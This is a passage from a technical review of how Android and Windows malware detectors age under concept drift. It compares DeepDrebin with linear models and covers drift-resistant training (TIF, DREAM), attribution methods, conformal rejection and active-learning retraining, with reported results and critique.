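Earlier layers often did better than the last hidden layer, even when the linear classifiers learned only from the original data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds and from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA. The gains were much smaller on datasets with noisy images (1 to 5 points) or new styles (2 points or less). Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled examples of the changed data, which someone deploying a detector wouldn't have in advance. But in their detailed tests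 on datasets with changed group proportions, the next-to-last hidden layer always did better than the last one, so the result doesn't depend entirely on having those examples.

The Waterbirds results also show the difference between the strong and the weak sense of lasting. With labelled examples of the changed data, the last two hidden layers were almost equal, at 94.0% and 93.9%. With only the original data, the earlier layer reached 86.7% and the last 79.4%. The last hidden layer had therefore kept the information, but a rule learned from it on the old data transferred less well.

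Uselis and Oh suggest that earlier layers do better because their outputs move less when the data change. They measure this with

$$\text{sens}_l = \left|1 - \frac{\text{dist}_l(\text{old}, \text{new})}{\text{dist}_l(\text{old}, \text{old})}\right|$$

where $\text{dist}_l$ is the average squared distance between the representations of two sets of examples in layer $l$. A value of 0 means that new examples are as far from the old ones as the old ones are from each other. For groups that were rare in training, the last hidden layer had clearly higher values than the layers before it.

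One could calculate the same measure for each month of Android apps, in the raw features and in both of DeepDrebin's hidden layers. The division in the measure makes layers with different scales comparable. Malware and benign apps would have to be measured separately, because malware moving further from benign apps does not hurt detection.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that deeper features always stay useful longer, but they don't show that raw inputs stay useful longest. None of them compares a hidden layer with a linear classifier on raw pixels, which would do badly on most photographs. The experiments also suggest that DeepDrebin's first hidden layer may stay useful longer than its second.

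### How quickly malware moves away from what a network knows

Harang and Ducau (2018), in *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, measured change in Windows programs from January 2017 to April 2018. They collected 3 million files a month and trained a separate network on each month's files. Each network had four hidden layers and an output layer that gives low confidence to files unlike those in the training data. They then ran each network on the files from all later months.

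The share of files with very low confidence rose by about 1 percentage point a quarter, while the share with very high confidence fell by about 4. Harang and Ducau conclude that drift comes more from familiar malware disappearing than from new malware arriving. The numbers don't fully support this. About 70% of the files were benign, so the trends may reflect ordinary software as much as malware. The figures also imply that the share with medium confidence rose by about 3 points a quarter, and those files could include altered versions of known programs as well as new programs.

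WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, gives better evidence that a network can recognise a new malware family. The network trained in January had no WannaCry samples in its training data, yet it classified 56% of WannaCry samples with high confidence and detected more than 99.9% of those. For another family, HWorld, it classified only about 3% of samples with high confidence. WannaCry presumably resembled earlier ransomware, but a linear model might have used that resemblance too, and the study didn't include one.

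Harang and Ducau also report that individual families hardly changed. For nine common families, they measured the distance from each month's samples to the nearest sample of the same family from January 2017. Only one family, a worm called Ramnit-A, may have drifted noticeably. The distances were between the 1,024 numbers that go into the network, although the result is sometimes taken to be about the network's internal features. If the inputs for a family barely change, a shallow model should also keep recognising it. Harang and Ducau also chose families that appeared in every month, which leaves out any that died out or changed so much that they were renamed. In *LAMDA*, which follows ten common Android families for over a decade, several stayed stable while others changed considerably.

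### Hidden features that stand for behaviours

*DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adds a second network, an autoencoder, rather than relying on ordinary training to produce lasting features. The autoencoder compresses each app into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the app's features from that list. Some of the numbers must match behaviours that analysts have labelled, such as remote control or secret downloads.

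To detect drift, the system gives the classifier both the original app and the rebuilt version. If the two predictions differ, the behaviours that the autoencoder found probably don't describe the app well, so the system sends the app to an analyst. The analyst can correct the app's label and its list of behaviours, and the system uses both to retrain the classifier and the autoencoder.

He and colleagues mainly test drift caused by malware families missing from the training data, rather than by the passage of time. Their method detected this drift better than three earlier ones, raising ROC-AUC by an average of 11.5% to 13.6%. The retrained classifier's F1 was also higher than after ordinary retraining on the same number of analysed apps, by 168% with 10 apps, 22% with 30 and 6% with 100.

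These gains suggest that ordinary hidden features are a poor basis for learning new families from a handful of examples. But ordinary retraining doesn't get the analysts' descriptions of behaviour, which could help even if the classifier's own features were good. The gain is small with 100 apps, so ordinary retraining catches up quickly as the number of examples grows.

### Training a network to find lasting features

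*TIF* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests DeepDrebin with a method designed to produce lasting features, which would add little if ordinary training already produced them. The training apps are Android apps from 2014 and the test apps date from 2015 to June 2025, so the results concern time directly.

TIF, short for "temporal invariant training framework", divides the training apps by month. In its first stage, the network learns to place each app near one of several reference points for its class, which allows for the variety of malware families. The second stage continues this and adds a penalty on features that work better in some months than in others:

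$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\left(\frac{\partial R_e(s_e f)}{\partial s_e}\bigg|_{s_e=1}\right)^2$$

Here $E$ is the set of months, $f$ the network's score, and $R_e(s_e f)$ its average error in month $e$ after multiplying every score by $s_e$. Suppose a web address is a strong sign of malware in January but a weak one in December. A network that relies on it will be too confident in December, so multiplying its scores by less than 1 would reduce that month's error. The slope is then not zero, so the penalty pushes the network to rely less on the address.

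The table shows AUT for selected test years. It includes a linear model that limits the weights of unstable features, as proposed in *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*. The standard DeepDrebin here uses dropout.

| Model | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | Fall, 2015–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Drebin | 0.858 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.610 | 0.248 |
| Linear, limited weights | 0.824 | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.662 | 0.162 |
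| DeepDrebin without dropout | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.651 | 0.611 | 0.245 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.859 | 0.752 | 0.713 | 0.689 | 0.638 | 0.221 |
| DeepDrebin with TIF, by month | 0.928 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.717 | 0.665 | 0.263 |
| DeepDrebin with TIF, by quarter | 0.915 | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.690 | 0.225 |

These scores look high because they appear to be averages of the F1 for malware and the F1 for benign apps. If a tenth of the apps are malware, a detector that never flags anything gets about 0.47 on this measure.

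Without dropout, DeepDrebin scored almost the same as linear Drebin at the start and end, and slightly lower in 2017 and 2019. Hidden layers alone therefore gave no lasting advantage on these apps. With dropout, DeepDrebin was 0.028 ahead in 2023. That gain may have come from dropout making the network rely on more units, rather than from more general features.

TIF improves on ordinary training, which suggests that the standard network misses some useful features. But the monthly version's gain shrinks from 0.069 in 2015 to 0.027 in 2023. Zheng and colleagues say that TIF slows ageing, yet the monthly version declines more than the standard network because it starts much higher. The quarterly version keeps more of its lead, with a gain of 0.052 in 2023, and declines about as fast as the standard network.

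With limited weights, the linear model also scores 0.052 higher than linear Drebin in 2023. It starts with the lowest score but declines the least, and from 2019 onwards it beats the standard DeepDrebin. In 2021 and 2023 it almost equals the monthly version of TIF. A model without hidden layers can therefore use at least some of the lasting information in these apps.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the parts of TIF separately. The first stage alone raised AUT by 0.043 in 2015 but had no effect by 2023. Adding the second stage without the penalty gave an AUT of 0.658 in 2023, and adding the penalty gave 0.665. The full method's score that year varies by about 0.008 between random seeds, so the 2023 gain could come mostly from the extra training on reference points.

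TIF helped more with known families than with new ones. Zheng and colleagues divided the test malware by whether its family appeared in the training data, then sorted each group by time and split it into ten parts. In the last part, TIF raised AUT from 0.714 to 0.756 for known families and from 0.658 to 0.682 for new ones. This fits the idea that TIF finds features that survive changes within a family, which are easier for a network to learn from a single year of apps than features shared with families that don't exist yet.

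They also examined the input features behind the network's verdicts on two families of adware, software that shows unwanted advertisements. They report that TIF relies more on signs of an app's purpose, such as reacting when the user unlocks the phone or installs an app, while standard DeepDrebin relies more on particular API calls. The lists overlap more than this suggests, since both of those signs are also among standard DeepDrebin's top three features for Hiddad, the family missing from the training data.

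They also examined a hidden representation directly. For each test period, they averaged the representations of all malware and compared that average with the one for the training malware. The two stayed more similar with TIF than with ordinary training. However, TIF explicitly trains the network to gather each class around its reference points, so some of this similarity is built in. A network that gave every app the same representation would score a perfect 1 but couldn't distinguish malware from benign apps. A more informative test would freeze both versions of the network, train the same kind of linear classifier on each one's 2014 representations, and compare how much malware the two classifiers catch in later years at the same false-alarm rate.

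## How far can a classifier be trusted when its hidden layers are not understood?

A detector can pass an ordinary test for reasons that have little to do with malware. Drebin and four other detectors did so in an experiment by Chow and colleagues, who collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play and the same numbers from other markets. In one arrangement, every benign app came from one of these two sources and every malicious app from the other. The researchers trained the five detectors on 20,000 apps arranged this way and tested them on 5,000 more, once with the same arrangement and once with the sources swapped. They drew the apps at random rather than by date, so ageing did not affect the results.

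The table gives F1 scores. For comparison, the last column shows the scores when the training and test apps of both classes came from Google Play. MalScan is a random forest that uses measurements of an app's call graph.

| Detector | Same arrangement | Sources swapped | Google Play only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.899 | 0.082 | 0.776 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.904 | 0.067 | 0.788 |
| MalScan | 0.814 | 0.080 | 0.841 |
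| RAMDA | 0.844 | 0.061 | 0.524 |
| HCC | 0.936 | 0.076 | 0.813 |

After the swap, all five detectors did worse than one that flags every app, which would score about 0.10 even if only 5% of the test apps were malware. Neither DeepDrebin's hidden layers nor HCC's training on malware families stopped the detector from learning where apps came from instead of what they did. The ordinary test scores didn't reveal the problem, since HCC had the highest score and still collapsed with the rest after the swap.

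The market affected scores even without this misleading clue. When trained on Google Play apps of both classes, DeepDrebin and Drebin scored only 0.25 and 0.27 on apps from other markets.

### A good record and a known reason

People can trust a detector because it has done well in tests or because they know why it works. DeepDrebin scored well, at 0.904, which justifies expecting about the same score on more apps from the same arrangement of markets. But the result doesn't show which changes would affect the score. Someone who knew that the network relied on signs of an app's market could have predicted that swapping the sources would make the score collapse, and that a change in how malware sends text messages would make little difference.

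Knowing why a classifier gave a score can help predict how far the score will fall if a certain string disappears, but not whether malware authors will drop that string next year. A record of the classifier's performance through past changes can be more useful here. In the yearly tests on Transcendent, DeepDrebin's AUT over the first year after training ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. An operator who retrains once a year could plan around that range, as long as the coming year resembles one of the four in the record.

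### Explaining individual verdicts

Analysts who can't interpret a network's hidden layers usually use attribution instead. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, need no access to the network's weights. Both make many copies of an app, delete random features from each, and run the detector on them. They then fit a linear model that predicts the detector's output from the remaining features, and this model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payout fairly among players.

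Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, adapted this approach to security. Their method, also called LEMNA, replaces the single linear model with a mixture of $K$ of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\,(\beta_j \cdot x + \epsilon_j)$$

Here $\beta_j$ holds the weights of model $j$, $\pi_j$ is its share of the mixture and $\epsilon_j$ is random noise. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says LEMNA aims to handle curved decision boundaries and features that depend on each other. Guo, Mu and colleagues tested LEMNA on a malware classifier and on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs. They reported much higher fidelity than existing methods. Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how closely an explanation matches what the network does.

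Other researchers have not confirmed that advantage. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared LEMNA, LIME and SHAP with three methods that use the network's weights: simple gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested all six on a network of DeepDrebin's design and on three other systems, which look for malicious PDF files, Android malware in raw bytecode, and vulnerable source code. Besides accuracy, they checked whether the explanations were short enough to read and stable between runs. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation did best overall, so an operator who has the network's weights has little reason to use LEMNA.

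The methods can also contradict each other. For one piece of source code, relevance propagation scored two variables as supporting the network's classification, while LIME scored the same two as opposing it. An analyst who saw only one of these explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

*SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in security, says LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) gives the same ranking. Both papers cite earlier comparisons for this, so they aren't new evidence against LEMNA. The 2021 paper adds that the accuracy of LIME and SHAP varies with the type of model and the dataset, and that their results can change from one run to the next.

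Despite these problems, attributions can expose misleading clues. In all four systems, Warnecke and colleagues found features that contributed strongly to the predictions but had nothing to do with security. This was true even of the PDF detector, which had an F1 of 0.994 on its test data. Attributions might have exposed the market problem too, but only if someone had recognised the highlighted strings as signs of a market.

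### What an attribution leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful attribution may not show how a detector will respond to change. Suppose, as an invented example, that an app has permission to send text messages and also hides its icon, and that a detector gives it a score of 1. Three different rules could produce that score:

| Rule | Score with both features | Score with only one | Shapley value of each |
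|---|---|---|---|
| Both features must be present | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each feature adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either feature is enough | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score across all the orders in which the features could be added. If a rule requires both of two features, the one added second gets all the credit, and if either is enough, the one added first does. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so it averages 0.5 under either rule.

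An analyst would see the same explanation for all three detectors. But if the next version of the malware stops hiding its icon, one detector misses it, another halves its score, and the third is unaffected. A linear model only adds up the contributions of its features, so the attribution shows what will happen when one is removed. For a network, the analyst has to delete features in combination and rerun the detector to find out.

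### When the explanations change

*LAMDA* tracks how a network's SHAP attributions change from month to month. For each month, it computes them for 100 apps and lists the 100 features with the most influence. It then compares the lists for neighbouring months using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

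From 2013 to 2025, the distance mostly stayed close to 0.9, so neighbouring months shared only about 18 of their 100 features.

A fixed network applies the same rule every month, so its attributions change because the apps do. They also vary because each month's sample is a different set of just 100 apps, and because SHAP gives somewhat different results between runs. Comparing two samples from the same month would show how much of the 0.9 is noise.

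Stable explanations also don't show that a detector still works. On the older API Graph data, the distances were lower and gradually declined. With lists of 1,000 features, they stayed mostly below 0.3, so neighbouring months usually shared more than 800 features. Yet the benchmark's main network lost 22 points of F1 on those data. On the newer apps, the distance dropped sharply around September 2017, in a year when the detectors did badly. An operator who relied on changes in attributions to detect problems would have had no warning in either case.

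Kamol and colleagues grouped the features by type. The table shows each group's share of total SHAP influence, in percent, for models trained on apps from 2013.

| Feature group | 2014 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| Requested permissions | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| Restricted API calls | 14.9 | 17.0 |
| Suspicious API calls | 10.2 | 16.3 |
| Intent filters (the messages an app's components respond to) | 12.3 | 9.8 |

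No group's share moved by more than about 6 points, although all six models lost more than 54 points of F1 with these features. The features within a group can change a lot without changing its share, as when one web address replaces another. SHAP also measures how much a feature influences the score, whether or not it pushes the score in the right direction. A permission that has become common in benign apps can keep all its influence while causing more false alarms.

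The graph features changed more. The share of influence from calls to Android's telephone functions fell from 14.3% to 4.8%, while the share from general statistics about the call graph's shape rose from 5.4% to 15.5%. These changes could help an analyst decide which features to replace, but they don't show whether the newly influential features are any good.

### Models that people can read

A linear model avoids many of these difficulties because its weights are its entire decision rule. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* could therefore find and limit the weights that caused the most decay. This would be much harder in a network, where a feature's effect depends on what else the app contains.

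Readable weights don't prevent decay. The linear SVM in *LAMDA* lost more than half of its F1, and Drebin failed the market test almost as badly as DeepDrebin. The weights help only if someone reads them, understands what thousands of strings mean and acts in time.

Decision trees are readable in a different way, because one can write each branch as a rule, such as "if the file has this import and high entropy, it is malware". In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) tested whether changes in such rules can be used to detect concept drift. They trained a new tree for every two-month period on Windows programs from the six largest malware families in a recent dataset. The trees were at most six levels deep and used only 10 features.

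For each tree, they measured how heavily the rules use feature $i$:

$$s_i = \sum_{r \in R} \frac{\text{conditions in } r \text{ that use feature } i}{\text{all conditions in } r}$$

A feature that appears in two of a rule's four conditions gets 0.5 from that rule. Kalný and colleagues scaled the features' totals to add up to 1, compared them between successive periods, and checked whether the changes predicted the change in accuracy in the next period.

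The best version had an average correlation of 0.42 with the later change in accuracy, but it used trees that distinguish one malware family from another. For trees that separate a family from benign programs, which is closer to what a detector does, average correlations were only around 0.2 and varied widely between families. One measure of change had a correlation of 0.8 for the family wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same result would have had opposite meanings for the two families. With so few two-month periods to compare, some of these values could be due to chance.

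Kalný and colleagues also tested another warning sign, the share of programs that a conformal method rejected. Its average correlation was lower, at 0.23, but it did better for some pairs of families, so the two signals might work well together. A practical drawback of the tree method is that it needs labels from each new period to train the next tree, and anyone who has those labels can measure the old detector's accuracy on them.

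### Setting doubtful apps aside

Conformal rejection doesn't require readable weights or an understanding of the hidden layers. In simplified form, it compares each new app with labelled apps that the detector didn't train on, and sets the new app aside if it looks too unusual for the class the detector chose. Kan and colleagues used a system called Transcendent, which shares its name with the dataset.

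1. Train the detector on some of the labelled apps and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Give every calibration app a score $\alpha$ for how poorly it fits its class. For an SVM, this can come from the app's position relative to the decision boundary. For DeepDrebin, Kan and colleagues used the network's output probabilities.
3. When a new app arrives, let the detector choose a class and compute the same score, $\alpha_{\text{new}}$.
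4. Calculate the share of the $n$ calibration apps in that class that fit no better than the new one:

$$p = \frac{|\{i : \alpha_i \geq \alpha_{\text{new}}\}|}{n}$$

5. Accept the verdict if $p$ is above a threshold chosen in advance for that class. Otherwise, send the app to an analyst.

Suppose the detector calls an app malware, and only 6 of 200 malicious calibration apps fit the class at least as poorly. Then $p$ is 0.03, and with a threshold of 0.10 the app goes to the analyst. The low $p$ means that the app would be unusual among the malware the detector already knows, not that it has a 3% chance of being malware.

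Over 48 months, rejection raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.54 and DeepDrebin's from 0.49 to 0.61. It set aside 29,391 apps for Drebin (15% of the test apps) and 35,127 for DeepDrebin (17%). Setting apps aside at random would leave F1 about the same on average, so the method picks out apps that the detectors are likely to get wrong. But the higher scores presumably cover only the apps the detectors kept, and someone still has to deal with the rejected apps.

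DeepDrebin gained three times as much as Drebin, which suggests that its outputs carry more information about its own mistakes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DeepDrebin rejected about 5,700 more apps and used a different score for how well an app fits. Making both models reject the same number of apps each month would give a fairer comparison.

The protection from rejection also weakens over time. Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin with rejection had an AUT of 0.78, about the same as when Kan and colleagues updated it every month with labels for a quarter of the new apps. Over all 48 months, its AUT was 0.61 with rejection and 0.79 with the updates, which implies that rejection alone gave an AUT of roughly 0.45 in the last two years. The calibration apps come from 2014 and become outdated along with the detector.

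Rejection probably wouldn't have helped much in the market experiment either. After the swap, a benign app from the source that had supplied the malware would resemble typical malware by the detector's measure. Its $p$ would be high, so the false alarm would not be rejected. Rejection can also miss new malware that closely resembles benign apps in DeepDrebin's hidden layers, because the verdict and the measure of fit both depend on those layers.

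### Updating with new labels

Retraining is a more direct remedy. Kan and colleagues tested monthly retraining on all the new apps. They also tested a version of active learning in which someone labels only the apps with the least certain predictions, and these are added to the training data. The table gives the AUT over 48 months when the share of malware in the training data is not tuned.

| Method | Apps labelled | Apps set aside | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
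|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Rejection | 0 | 29,391 / 35,127 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Active learning, 1% a month | 1,993 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% a month | 10,052 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 10% a month | 20,127 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Active learning, 25% a month | 50,355 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Retraining on everything | 201,490 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

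Full retraining added about 0.30 to Drebin's AUT and 0.33 to DeepDrebin's. The two models' AUT never differed by more than 0.05, except with rejection. For an operator who can get labels, how often to update the detector matters far more than whether it has hidden layers.

Labelling 1% of the apps, or about 42 a month, improved either model more than rejecting tens of thousands. Labels improve the detector for every later app, whereas rejection only removes doubtful ones. The two methods can also be combined, since an analyst who checks a rejected app produces a label that can be used in the next round of training.

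Which model does better still depends on the period. With 1% of apps labelled, Drebin led by 0.72 to 0.66 over the first two years, but DeepDrebin was slightly ahead over all four. Without updates, DeepDrebin led over the first two years and Drebin over all four. A detector's record without updates is therefore a poor guide to how it will compare with others once someone starts updating it.

Kamol and colleagues found similar benefits over a longer period. They used Chen, Ding and Wagner's 2023 active-learning method, which updates the detector each month with a fixed number of new labels. With static features, the detector's F1 for 2018 to 2025 was 61.7 with 50 labels a month, 67.2 with 100, 70.1 with 200 and 70.5 with 400. The six models without updates scored between 28 and 36, so even 50 labels a month made a large difference. Going from 200 to 400 added only 0.4 points.

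The updating method also matters. CADE, another adaptation method, looks for apps that lie far from the known classes in a learned representation. With 400 labels a month it scored 20.6, lower than any of the models that were not updated. Its underlying classifier is different, so the updates may not explain the low score, but having a safeguard is not enough. An operator needs a performance record for the whole system, including the part that chooses which apps to label.

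All these results probably overstate the benefit of retraining, because the researchers had labels that would not have been available at the time. Kan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle, yet monthly retraining needs them within weeks. Some verdicts change even later. *LAMDA* found that 5.2% of its malware from 2017 now counts as benign. The amount of labelling is another obstacle. Labelling everything in this sample would mean about 138 apps a day, and Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label only 80 a day by hand. They treat full retraining as an upper limit rather than a realistic plan.

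Retraining on new labels also can't remove a misleading clue that is still present in the new data. If malware and benign apps kept coming from different markets, a detector retrained every month would keep learning to recognize the market, and its AUT would stay high until the mix changed. Chow and colleagues recommend taking both classes from the same market and reporting results for each market separately, so that the worst result is visible before anyone relies on the detector.
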